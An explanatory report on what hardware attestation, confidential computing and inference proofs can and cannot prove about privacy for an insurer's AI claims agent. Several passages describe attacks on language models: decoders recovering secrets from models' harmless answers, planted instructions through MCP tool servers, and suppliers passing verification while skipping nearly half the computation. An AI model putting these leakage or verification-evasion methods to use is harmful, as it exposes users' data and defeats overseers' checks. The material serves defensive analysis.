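Dedicated hardware keeps other customers off the machine, which removes many of the side channels. ANSSI suggests renting or owning whole servers. Hurst gives the example of a certificate authority that runs its signing operations in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which get dedicated resources. But Amazon both designs and operates that system, so the customer has to trust one company in both roles. If the insurer is more worried about the operator than about other customers, it needs the hardware in a building that the operator does not control, and large GPU servers are expensive to own.

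A customer can also divide control among several companies. The cloud company runs the machine, a different company verifies its reports, and the insurer or a third party holds the keys. A dishonest cloud company then cannot approve its own altered software. ANSSI warns that a failure at any of these companies, or in the connection between them, can stop the whole system. Dividing control also doesn't protect against a forged report with a valid signature, because an independent verifier would accept it too.

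Proof of location addresses the case where an attacker uses a stolen attestation key to pass off a machine in a garage as a trusted one. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data center. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which customers accept only specific processors they know are in secure places. Several blockchain projects have begun to build such checks. Intel suggests that platform owners identify which processor certificates they hold, so that customers can tell who guards a machine.

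For the insurer, this could mean keeping a list of the cloud company's processors and rejecting any report signed with another chip's key, even if the report's contents looked correct. The cloud company would have to supply or at least confirm the list, so the insurer would again be relying on the operator's word, this time about where its machines are. The list would still help against outsiders, who are much more likely than a large cloud company to open a server and attach an interposer.

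Hurst advises assuming that every generation of hardware will eventually lose its root keys, and replacing secrets regularly so that a break exposes only current ones. He also recommends encrypting the most sensitive data separately inside the application. The insurer could change its disk keys and database passwords on a schedule, and encrypt claim files the agent does not need with a key that the cloud machine never receives. Neither measure protects the demand letter the agent is working on, because the model has to read it in plaintext.

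## Which privacy claims can attestation support?

An AI supplier's promise that the insurer's data "stays private" can mean at least eight different things. Attestation gives good evidence for some of them and none for others, even if the report is valid, the connection ends at the right machine and nobody has broken the chip.

| Promise | Does attestation support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator cannot read the data in memory | Yes, if the hardware holds | The chip isolates the memory, and the report shows that isolation is on |
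| Only approved code receives the data | Yes, if the hardware holds | The measurement identifies the code, and the customer can withhold keys from any other |
| The supplier does not keep the data | Only if someone has also inspected the code | A program that saves every prompt can run in the same isolated memory |
| The supplier does not train on the data | Only if someone has also inspected the code | Training needs a copy, so a reviewer must confirm that the code never sends one out |
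| The output reveals nothing it should not | No | Approved code can give a revealing answer |
| The data stays in a given country | No | The report has no field for the machine's location |
| The data serves only an agreed purpose | No, except for very narrow programs | The purpose depends on what people do with the output |
| The data is gone after deletion | No | A measurement cannot rule out copies elsewhere |

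### What the hardware enforces

Attestation best supports the claim that the operator cannot read memory. The main exceptions are side channels and equipment attached to the memory bus.

"Operator" is a vague word, though. *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), from the conference of Germany's federal and state data-protection authorities (DSK), explains that the technology grew out of the need to keep customers who share a cloud company's hardware from seeing each other's data. Keeping data from the cloud company itself is much harder. The authorities therefore want any assessment to distinguish between groups of the operator's employees and contractors. A supplier may have good grounds to promise that one dishonest administrator cannot read the insurer's claims, but poor grounds to promise that the cloud company as a whole cannot.

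For the promise about approved code, the difficulty is who did the approving. ANSSI notes that cloud companies often put their own software into a customer's confidential virtual machine, including the firmware that starts it and a virtual version of the trusted platform module. If outsiders cannot read that software, the insurer is approving it blind. Sardar (2025), in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, compared the three largest clouds:

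| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can read and rebuild the virtual machine's firmware | Yes | No | No |
| The virtual trusted platform module runs inside the confidential virtual machine | No | Yes | No |
| Customers can fetch the original evidence directly | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the three met all the criteria in July 2025.

Both promises also cover only the attested machine. Few cloud customers use only virtual machines that they control. ANSSI argues that if the cloud company's own database or key-management service also handles the data, the customer has to trust the company's entire environment and loses most of the advantage.

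### Retention and training

A program in isolated memory can keep a prompt by writing it to a disk or including it in an error message that goes to a monitoring service. The hardware also supports storage. The Swiss cyber agency NCSC describes how a trusted execution environment can seal its results and save them for later. Many AI services also cache prompts, meaning they keep the numbers computed from a prompt so that a follow-up request starts faster. The insurer's contract should specify whether caching counts as retention.

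To support a promise of zero retention, a reviewer has to find every place where the program can write or send data and confirm that no prompt goes there. The measurement then ties the review to the running machine. The review should also include the customer's end of the connection. In its audit of WhatsApp's attested service, Trail of Bits found that the app could log sensitive data about AI requests on the user's own device. No report from the server could have revealed this problem, which Trail of Bits rated low in severity.

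The promise about training follows largely from the one about retention, since nobody can train on data that never leaves the machine. But the reviewer must also look for derived data. OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data derived from two mathematicians' usage had helped improve its models. A program might export such data without storing a complete prompt.

A hash of the model's weights adds a little evidence. If the weights have the same hash in March and in June, the model the insurer uses has not learned from the prompts it received in between. The supplier could still use those prompts to train its next model on other machines.

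### The junior analyst and the board's accounts

Suppose a company runs an internal assistant entirely on attested machines, with inspected code that stores no prompts. The company has given the assistant its whole document store, including draft accounts that only the board and the finance team may open. The assistant splits each document into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an *embedding*), and keeps these in a *vector database*. When someone asks a question, the assistant converts it into an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and passes them to the model.

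A junior analyst asks how the last quarter went. The closest passages come from the board's draft accounts, and the assistant summarizes them accurately.

An AI system can pass every attestation check, hide its data from the operator and run the approved code exactly as written, yet still give an analyst figures that the company meant to keep from junior staff. According to CrowdStrike's *Data Leakage*, systems that retrieve documents for a model often bypass the access controls on the originals. Praetorian's *Where AI Systems Leak Data* adds that such exposure mostly arises in the transitions between components, so a company that reviews each component in isolation can miss it. Both firms sell security services, but the mechanism is clear without relying on their word. The search ranks passages by similarity of meaning, regardless of who may read them.

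Confidential computing offers *confidentiality* in the narrow sense that software and people outside the protected environment cannot read what is inside. *Privacy* also concerns who receives information from the authorized system, for what purpose and for how long. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity treats a flow of information as private if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A claimant expects a diagnosis to go from the doctor to the insurer's claims team but not to its marketing department, even if both departments encrypt their computers.

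The board's accounts are not personal data, so the analyst's case is an access control failure rather than a privacy breach. If the document were a colleague's medical claim, the same failure would be a privacy breach, and the attestation report would still be valid.

The developers could fix this by making the program check the asker's permissions before it retrieves anything. Attestation could then help show that the running program includes the check. But the list of permissions is ordinary data that administrators change every day. If they have put the analyst in the wrong group, the attested program will follow the faulty list.

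### Secrets in harmless answers

Memory encryption protects data only until the program sends its answer, which can contain more than a reader would notice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number, told them never to reveal it, and then asked for unrelated things. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. The researchers trained small decoder models to guess it from the harmless answers, using 1,000 secrets for each model and length. They then tested the decoders on secrets held back from training.

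| Length of the secret | Best results | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro: whole secret recovered in 100% of cases | 1% |
| 4 digits | Claude Opus 4.6: 82%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 44% | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 41% of individual digits | 10% |

These are best cases, because the researchers chose the most revealing type of prompt for each model. Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, never leaked more than chance at four or more digits.

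Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression. A model that has to protect a 7 tends to avoid writing 7 elsewhere, and a decoder can learn to detect the omission. Stricter instructions made the leak worse. The decoder got about 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits right, no better than guessing, when the model had a one-line instruction to keep the secret, and 64% when it had a long confidentiality policy.

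The attack on numbers works only if the attacker knows how long the secret is and the system's instructions name the value to protect. Results for ordinary text were weaker. When the team tried to infer details such as health conditions from Claude Opus 4.6's routine writing, the decoder flagged 64% of the details that were true of the user, but also about 32% of those that were not. The tests date from April 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

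An attacker who has the model's weights can infer secrets in its prompt without a trained decoder. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes a method that inserts each possible secret into the prompt and calculates how likely the model would be to give the observed answers. The method identified 24 of 50 four-digit PINs exactly from roughly 20 answers by the open model Qwen3-8B. The attacker also needs the prompt's template, which a company running an open model might not consider secret.

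None of these attacks targets the hardware. The insurer's agent emails opposing lawyers, who have a reason to study its messages closely.

### What differential privacy adds

*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, puts a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about any one person. It works by adding random noise. A program M has differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D' that differ only in one person's records, and any set S of possible outputs,

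`Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D') in S]`

A small ε means that the output would have been almost as likely without that person's records.

Suppose the insurer publishes the number of whiplash claims in a town, and the true number is 412. Someone who knows about every resident but one, and has counted 411 claims, would learn from the exact figure that the last resident had claimed. To prevent this, the program can add noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with scale 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the noise moves the count by 2 on average, so the insurer might publish 409 or 415. The definition then limits the change in probability to a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. A reader who thought it 50% likely that the resident had claimed could come to think it at most 62% likely.

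The values of ε add up. If the insurer publishes ten such counts that all include the same resident, the total is 5, the factor rises to about 148, and the same reader could become 99% sure. The program therefore has to track a *privacy budget* and stop answering when the budget runs out.

Attestation and differential privacy complement each other. A reviewer can check that a program adds noise correctly, and attestation can then show that a machine is running that program. The privacy budget is a weak point, because the program may have to save its record of the budget on a disk that the host controls. The host can't read or alter the sealed record, but it can restart the program with an older copy that omits some of the queries. To prevent this, the program needs a counter that the host cannot reset.

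Differential privacy suits statistics about many people. It can also protect training by limiting each example's influence on the model and adding noise to the total. It cannot protect a claimant in the agent's reply to the claimant's own lawyer, because a useful settlement figure has to depend heavily on that claimant's injuries, and a small ε rules out such dependence.

### Purpose and deletion

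Attestation can support a purpose limit well if the program can do only one thing. Suppose a hospital and an insurer want to know how many patients appear in both their records. They can agree on a short program that takes two lists and returns only that number, so neither side can use it for anything else. After inspecting the program, each can release its data only to a machine whose attested measurement matches it.

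A language model server, by contrast, accepts any request. An approved program could summarize a claimant's injuries to settle a claim or to decide whom to refuse a policy next year, and its measurement would be the same either way. The insurer's employees can also reuse an answer for another purpose weeks later.

Deletion differs from zero retention because copies of the data already exist. An attested program can prove that it received a deletion command and perhaps that it erased a file. To prove that all the data is gone, the supplier would have to show that no backup, cache or log still contains it, which a measurement of one machine cannot establish. If the supplier has trained a model on the data, erasing the original record does not change the model's weights.

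A better way to delete a claim file is to encrypt every copy under one key and then destroy the key, which makes all the copies unreadable. The insurer should hold the key itself or leave it with an independent broker, because a supplier that keeps it sealed on its own disk could restore an old copy of the key. Destroying the key doesn't affect data that an authorized program has already decrypted and passed on.

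### Opaque's 46 exposure vectors

Opaque (2026) counts 46 "exposure vectors", or ways in which AI systems expose data, in eight categories:

| Opaque's category | The leak | Would an attested environment stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-in-use | The operator's staff can see plaintext while the model runs | Yes, if the hardware holds |
| Operational | Monitoring tools log prompts by default | Only if the measured configuration prevents it |
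| Proof gap | The company cannot show what ran or which rules applied | Partly: it can show which software ran |
| Agent identity | Agents and tools exchange data without verifying each other | Partly, if both ends support attestation |
| Policy gap | The company sets rules but does not enforce them at runtime | Partly, if the measured software enforces them |
| Agent output | Agents send data to destinations that nobody has checked | No, unless the software also restricts destinations |
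| Access control | Permissions on the original files do not carry over to the vector database | No |
| AI derivative | Deleted records survive in embeddings, weights, snapshots and caches | No |

Isolation alone fully addresses only the data-in-use category. The analyst's case falls under access control, and the stored copies that make deletion hard to prove fall under AI derivative. An attested machine would produce the same valid report whether or not either problem was present.

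Telemetry, the automatic reporting of a system's activity to its operators, is between these extremes. Opaque's sample attestation document is for a workload whose policy denies outsiders access to its logs and command line, so an administrator couldn't simply open the logs. The policy also sends all the workload's network traffic through an attested proxy. But if it permits a connection to a monitoring service, the application can still send prompts there, so somebody has to read both the policy and the code.

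The count of 46 comes from Opaque, which sells protection against these leaks and says it validated the work with Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Microsoft's Azure, all of which sell confidential computing. Its slides do not divide the 46 among the categories, so readers cannot calculate what share attestation would stop. The count also doesn't measure how often each leak occurs or how much damage it does. One badly configured vector database could expose more data than dozens of rarer faults. Opaque also sells controls on agents' actions alongside the isolated environment, and argues in its slides that customers need both.

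### Where is the machine?

AMD's report identifies a chip but not its location. A processor cannot reliably determine its own location, because any satellite signal or network address would reach it through equipment that the host controls. According to Sardar, the cloud company is the only source for the location in public clouds, and customers also have to trust the company for the machine's identifier.

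Response time can limit how far away a machine could be. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a computer in Frankfurt sends a new challenge and receives the answer within 4 milliseconds, the machine that answered is at most 400 kilometers away. Forwarding the challenge to a more distant machine would add delay. But the area within 400 kilometers of Frankfurt includes parts of France and Switzerland, so the test cannot show that the machine is in Germany. It also fails if someone has stolen the key that signs the answer.

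Ubuntu's *Sovereign clouds* is more optimistic, arguing that attestation makes sovereignty "programmable". A customer's policy can specify acceptable hardware, firmware and configurations, and Ubuntu also lists geography as a possible condition. This is right for hardware and firmware, because the chip signs that information. But if a policy requires the machine to be in Germany, the evidence of its location still comes mostly from the cloud company.

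Location also doesn't determine whose law applies. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it in Frankfurt. Attestation has some value here, since a company that cannot decrypt the data has less to hand over. *Digital sovereignty*, as European governments use the term, covers more than confidentiality, since a foreign cloud company could shut down a service even if it cannot read the data. In a joint statement, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and ANSSI (2025) list confidentiality, availability and control of infrastructure among the risks of depending on foreign technology.

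Carina Hilt, deputy press spokesperson for the BSI, told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty" and that it does not remove dependencies on other services such as identity and key management. Sardar and colleagues quote the statement as support for their findings on attested TLS, but the quoted words do not mention TLS and would be true even if every attested connection were secure.

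*Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026) goes further, arguing that European sovereignty is "broken" because customers must trust chip makers outside Europe. That is too strong as a verdict on every use of the technology, but a European company that relies on certificates from Intel, AMD or Nvidia does depend on an American company. The BSI now publishes separate sovereignty criteria, called C3A, which build on the security criteria in its C5 catalogue, according to heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*.

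### What weight does the law give attestation?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, does not require attestation. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost, and gives encryption as an example. If the insurer has customers in the EU, it could use attestation reports as evidence that it protected their medical records during processing. Article 5 requires it to demonstrate compliance, so it should keep the reports and the policy that its verifier applied.

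But security is one duty among several. Article 5 separately limits what companies may use personal data for and how long they may keep it, and attestation offers little evidence that they comply with either limit. The insurer also needs a lawful reason to process the records at all.

The most specific guidance from data-protection regulators is the DSK's resolution of June 2025. The DSK recommends confidential cloud computing as an additional layer of defense that typically protects well against other customers and individual insiders, but it advises companies to assume that the cloud operator can access the data. It rejects the advertising claim that control over processing passes entirely to the customer, since the operator can still shut down the service or delete the data. It also warns that data may briefly be in plaintext when a system switches from storage keys to processing keys.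 Companies should check suppliers' claims against a defined attacker and document their conclusions. The resolution is not legally binding, but a company that ignored it would struggle to justify that to a German regulator.

Transfers outside the EU are a harder problem. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published recommendations for transfers to countries whose authorities have excessive access to data. It accepted strong encryption where the recipient never needs the unencrypted data and the sender keeps the keys. Where a cloud company needs the data unencrypted, the board could not envisage an effective technical measure. Language models need unencrypted prompts, so this case applies to them. Suppliers can argue that a trusted execution environment makes a difference, because the unencrypted data exists only inside a chip that the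 cloud company cannot read. This argument is worth considering because the recommendations predate confidential GPUs. But the DSK assumes that the operator can get access, which weakens the argument, and a company would be unwise to base a transfer on attestation alone.

The EU's financial-sector rules come closer to describing the technology. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. A supplementary regulation, 2024/1774, requires these companies to have rules for encrypting data in use where necessary. If they cannot encrypt it, they must process it in a "separated and protected environment" or take equivalent measures. A confidential virtual machine fits that description well, and attestation can help show an auditor that the environment was in place. A company could also comply by using a well-guarded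 server of its own.

Opaque's slides go well beyond this and claim that DORA, the EU's AI Act and HIPAA, an American health-privacy law, "now require runtime proof". The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and HIPAA's security rule requires controls that record activity in systems holding health data. Ordinary logs can serve both purposes, and neither law requires a signature from a chip. More modestly, eco, a German internet industry association, promotes a white paper that presents confidential computing as a key technology for meeting data-protection requirements. That claim is defensible if it does not mean that the technology is sufficient on its own.

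Certification schemes are only starting to cover confidential computing. ANSSI concluded that the technology alone does not meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French scheme for trusted clouds. That section is meant to protect data from non-European law. An international standard was still in draft in mid-2026, with the overview of concepts in DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 25093-1* (2026) open for comment until September 3. Germany has already adopted criteria on confidential computing in its new C5 catalogue, which auditors must apply to all C5 audits that begin on or after June 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue C5:2026*.

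## Can the proof cover a whole AI workflow?

An attestation report describes one environment, but the insurer's agent sends a claimant's data through several. Suppose that besides using the email provider, the AI supplier and the claims database, the agent searches a document store of policy wordings and past settlements, which the cloud company runs as a managed service. The agent also reports its activity to an outside monitoring company. The rented cloud machine can produce an attestation report, but most of the other systems do not offer one.

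### The route of one demand letter

| Step | Who runs it | Attestation today | What the insurer knows without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the letter | The email provider | Rarely on offer | Which domain signed the message, if one did |
| Search the document store | The cloud company | Only if the insurer moves the store into a confidential virtual machine | The terms of the contract and any audit reports |
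| Call the model | The AI supplier | Some suppliers offer it | Which model it asked for, and the terms of the contract |
| Read and update the claim file | The insurer | Possible, but the insurer has little need of it | Whatever its own staff and logs can tell it |
| Send the reply | The email provider, then the recipient | Rarely from the provider, none from the recipient | That the provider accepted the message |
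| Report activity | The monitoring company | Rarely on offer | What the agent sent, but not what the company did with it |

An emailed letter usually passes through several mail servers, and each could read it unless the sender encrypted the message itself. Many domains sign their outgoing mail with DKIM. If the law firm's domain does, the insurer can confirm that the letter came from that domain and that nobody changed the signed parts on the way, but the signature is not evidence that the injuries are real.

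The document store is hard to cover. Forough and colleagues found that no deployed confidential-computing framework protects long-term vector stores, although researchers have built encrypted databases for more than a decade. The insurer could run the store in its own confidential virtual machine, but the measurement would identify only the database software, not the documents, which change every day. A dishonest host might restore last month's copy of the disk, and the agent would follow settlement guidance that the insurer had since withdrawn.

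At the model call, the insurer depends on the supplier it chose. Without attestation, it has little way to tell which model answered. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a supplier could save money unnoticed, such as sending requests to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights less precisely, dropping earlier parts of a conversation, or reusing an old answer to a similar question.

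The insurer runs the claims database itself, so it has no outside operator to check there. Attestation is more useful for checking the agent's cloud machine. The database can reject the agent's queries until that machine produces a fresh report.

The insurer could remove all prompts and names from the records it sends to the monitoring company, but the records would still show which tools the agent called, when, and how often. Forough and colleagues warn that such metadata can expose a company's business logic or the existence of a sensitive task. For example, forty database queries and a call to a fraud-scoring service reveal a lot about a claim, even if all message contents are encrypted. The cloud company can see much of the same pattern in the network traffic.

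### Valid reports from every machine

Suppose the insurer now hires an outside firm whose own agent checks medical bills. The insurer's agent sends the bills and gets back an approved total. The cloud machine, the billing firm's machine and the AI supplier's machine have all produced valid attestation reports.

The total could still have come from an ordinary server at the billing firm, unless the attested machine signs each message with a key that its report covers. The answer also has to contain the nonce from the insurer's request and a hash of the bills, so that nobody can substitute a signed total from another claim.

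The insurer also needs *provenance*, a record of which component influenced which result. The final settlement figure may depend on the letter, the billing total, staff notes and an old settlement from the document store. If the figure is wrong, three valid reports do not help anyone find out which of these caused it. Each signed message would have to include hashes of the inputs behind it:

`signed message = answer, nonce, Hash(request), Hash(inputs used)`

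Even this works only between parties that check each other directly. If the billing agent gets its prices from another company's agent, the billing firm may have verified that company's report, but the insurer never saw it. According to Forough and colleagues, whether the insurer can rely on the result depends on exactly what each party attested, the rules for delegation, and whether anyone authorized the billing firm to vouch for others. They found no complete method for combining attestations along such a chain, and consider this one of the field's more basic open problems.

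Instructions can also change as they pass along a chain of agents, a weakness that chains of ordinary programs mostly lack. In ordinary software, each service passes on a credential that lists exactly what the next one may do, but agents pass on instructions in plain language. "Check these bills for duplicates" could become "check and approve these bills" by the time it reaches the last agent, even if every machine along the way runs exactly the software it attested.

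Agents mostly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and each other through Agent2Agent (A2A), and neither specification includes attestation yet. Forough and colleagues describe a security analysis of MCP that found three weaknesses. A tool server can claim any permission, and it can insert messages that the model treats as coming from the user. When several servers are connected, their outputs also mix in the model's context with no record of which came from where. In 847 attack scenarios, these design choices raised the success rate of planted instructions by 23% to 41% compared with similar integrations without MCP. The same researchers proposed an extension, AttestMCP, that adds signed capabilities and authenticated messages, but no standard requires it.

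### Omega: many agents in one machine

Omega, a research system from the Technical University of Munich and the University of Lisbon, shortens the chain by running many agents and their language model inside a single confidential virtual machine with an attested GPU. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) object to giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine instead, because each machine takes about 18 seconds to start and an AMD server can hold only about 500.

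Agents from different companies that share a virtual machine need protection from each other. Omega uses a feature of AMD's processors that divides a virtual machine into privilege levels, where software at a lower level cannot access the memory of a higher one. A small monitor runs at the highest level. Below it, an orchestrator starts the agents, carries their messages and checks each tool call against a policy. The agents and the model run at the lowest level and have no direct access to the network or the disk, so an agent can send an email only through the orchestrator.

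Attestation happens in layers, so that Omega does not have to measure everything again for each request:

1. The chip measures the monitor at launch. The monitor then measures each part of the platform as it loads.
2. The user sends a nonce. The platform returns the chip's report, with the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a fresh public key in the report data. The user checks all this once and sets up an encrypted connection.
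3. When the user submits a task, Omega measures the agent's code, the model, any add-on weights and the policy, or reuses earlier measurements if it has them.
4. When the task is done, Omega adds measurements of the input, the user's policy and the result, and returns a combined report.

This report ties a particular answer to a combination of code, model, policy and input, which is much more than a launch measurement does. Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, and proved that if a user accepts the combined report, a genuine Omega machine computed that result for that request. The proof assumes that the chips' attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry from which it fetches agents and models.

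| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Attesting the platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Attesting the model | 15.6 seconds |
| Attesting the agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Attesting the input and output | About 0.2 seconds |
| Starting an agent | 181 times faster than starting a confidential virtual machine, 3.3 times slower than starting a container |
| Time per turn on web tasks | 5% to 20% less than with separate confidential virtual machines, 7% more than with ordinary ones, 36% more than with containers |
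| Memory for many idle agents | About a tenth of what separate confidential virtual machines need |

A container is a lightweight package that shares an operating system with other programs. The insurer would wait almost 26 seconds for attestation on the first letter, and about 0.2 seconds on later ones if the agent and model stayed the same. That delay is acceptable for a task that involves several model calls and an email.

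Bodea and colleagues claim that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential deployments. Their results don't quite support this, since agents in ordinary containers were clearly faster per turn. They also excluded the time spent calculating measurements from the comparison on web tasks. More importantly, the prototype they tested had neither the privilege levels nor the measured startup. They estimated that the missing switches between levels would add at most 0.03% to a task's duration, which is plausible because a ten-turn task would need only about 46 switches of 0.01 milliseconds each. But this estimate doesn't show whether agents are reliably isolated from each other, which the whole design depends on.

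The insurer could use a system like this only with a model it can load into the machine, such as one with open weights. A supplier that keeps its weights secret would have to agree to run them there. The email provider and the claims database would remain outside the machine in any case. Omega can check the identity of an outside tool before an agent uses it, but its design assumes the tool keeps behaving as measured, and it is not designed to defend against a later break-in.

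Forough and colleagues rate Omega as one of the more complete designs they reviewed, but give it only partial marks for freshness and provenance. When an agent in one machine hands a task to an agent in another company's machine, the combined report does not cover the second machine. Two AMD virtual machines also cannot share protected memory, because the processor encrypts each with a different key, so they have to exchange encrypted messages, which is slower. CAEC, a research system for newer Arm processors, lets machines that have attested each other share protected memory, and needed up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than sharing through encryption.

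There is also little evidence on how confidential mode performs with larger models or with many agents sharing one GPU. In tests on Nvidia's H100, it reduced throughput by 4% to 8%, but most of those tests used models of up to 70 billion parameters. Companies also lack a standard list of the evidence they should keep from such a chain to show a regulator.

### Signed execution records

An auditor who arrives months later will want to know what the agent did. A *tamper-evident log* uses the same running hash as a measurement register, but for the agent's actions, and the logging program signs the latest value. Here is the log for one letter, again with made-up hashes:

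| Record | Log value | Log value if someone removes the bill check |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0000 | 0000 |
| Read the letter | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| Looked up the claim file | a907 | a907 |
| Sent the bills for checking | 31bd | – |
| Set the settlement at $480,000 | e642 | 7f19 |
| Sent the email | 08d3 | c25a |

The machine signed 08d3. If an employee later deletes the bill check, the remaining records produce c25a instead, and the auditor notices the mismatch. The log therefore proves that the logging program received these records in this order and that nobody has altered them since.

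Someone could still cut off the end of the log. The first three records and an older signature on 31bd form a consistent log in which the agent never sent an email. To detect this, Omega numbers its entries with a counter that the host cannot turn back. It also returns the relevant part of the log with each result, so the user has a copy. Regularly publishing the latest value to an independent party would also make such a cut detectable, and a research system called BlockA2A does this on a blockchain.

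The log can also be incomplete because it contains only what reached the logging program. In Omega, an agent can reach the network only through the orchestrator, which makes it hard to act without leaving a record. An agent on an ordinary server could open another connection that bypasses the logging program. Omega also writes its records in batches, so a host that cut the power at the right moment might destroy the last few records.

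How much a signed receipt proves depends on who holds the signing key. Song points out that a supplier's receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Attestation improves on this by letting a measured logging program, which the supplier's staff cannot control, hold the key. The insurer then has to trust the program and the chip instead of the staff.

None of this shows that the agent acted correctly. Suppose the letter asked for $48,000 and the agent added a zero. The log would accurately record the wrong figure, along with the letter, the model and the time. This would help the insurer find the mistake and prove to a court that the record was not forged, but only someone who reads the letter and understands claims can tell that $480,000 is too much.

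The same applies to data from outside. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A trusted computer can prove which website the report came from, but not that it is raining. The paper adds that a trustworthy source can often stand in for trustworthy data, which is fair for a weather service but less so for a letter from the opposing lawyer.

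### Proofs that a model produced an answer

A *proof of inference* is a cryptographic alternative for machines without a trusted chip. The supplier publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which works like a hash. With each answer, it then sends a mathematical proof that this model produced the answer from the given prompt. The proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing else, including the weights.

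Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose that the supplier claims that A × B = C, where

`A = (1 2; 3 4)   B = (2 0; 1 5)   C = (4 10; 10 20)`

and a semicolon starts a new row. The checker picks random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and computes:

`B × r = (2, 11)`

`A × (2, 11) = (24, 50)`

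`C × r = (24, 50)`

The results agree. If the supplier had put 21 in the last place of C, the final line would be (24, 52). The supplier must fix C before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a billion steps, while this check takes about three million. Modern proof systems extend the idea so that the checker needs only the commitment and never sees the weights.

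Until recently, these proofs required too much computation to be practical for large models. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with 8 billion parameters, without describing the test setup. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models.

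In November, Anthropic released a system called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the answer in transit. FlashProve proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The proofs hide the model's weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

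*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a competing system, appeared the same month. It proves whole replies from models with about 30 billion parameters, while FlashProve checks one token per proof by default.

| | Sable, on a model with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Time to prove 4,096 tokens on one GPU | 92.5 seconds |
| Work compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times |
| Cost per 4,096-token request | 6.4 cents |
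| Size of the proof | 135 MiB |
| Time to check it on one processor core | 19 seconds |

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model, so for now the system suits open models and auditors.

Both systems produce proofs for a slightly different model from the one suppliers normally run. GPUs round their results, and the rounding can change with the number of requests they handle at once. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version ranked the same next token as most likely as the original model did 86.3% of the time, but its scores on two standard benchmarks fell by at most 1.7 percentage points.

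Song's FlashProve-Next, which has no connection with Anthropic, leaves the supplier's model as it is and checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation afterwards, allowing for rounding. If half of the work is wrong, each check has an even chance of missing it. With 105 checks, a supplier that made 2^64 attempts to find a lucky proof would have a total chance of success of at most

`2^64 × (1/2)^105 = 2^-41`

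or about one in two trillion. The weakness is in the condition. At the default settings, a supplier may skip just under half of the work on every response and still pass. Song argues that real cheating is cruder than this, since a supplier that switches to a cheaper model gets nearly everything wrong. That seems right for cost-cutting, but not for an attacker who wants to change one number in a settlement.

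A larger limitation for the insurer is that all these proofs concern only integrity, so the supplier still reads the medical records. "Zero-knowledge" protects the supplier's weights from the customer but not the customer's prompt from the supplier, so a company that wants to keep its data private needs a different product.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from single answers to the transcript of a whole agent run. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 100 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. This is fast enough for an audit. But proving that the agent processed a tool's output correctly does not prove that the output was true, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from what FlashProve-Next protects.

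### Computing on hidden data

*Homomorphic encryption* does protect the prompt. The customer encrypts its data, the server calculates with the encrypted numbers, and only the customer can decrypt the result. In a toy version, the secret key is 100,003. To encrypt a number below 100, the customer adds a random multiple of 100 and a random multiple of the key. To decrypt, it divides by the key and keeps the last two digits of the remainder.

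| Calculation | Encrypted value | Remainder | Decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500,218 | 203 | 3 |
| 4 | 700,125 | 104 | 4 |
| 3 + 4 | 1,200,343 | 307 | 7 |
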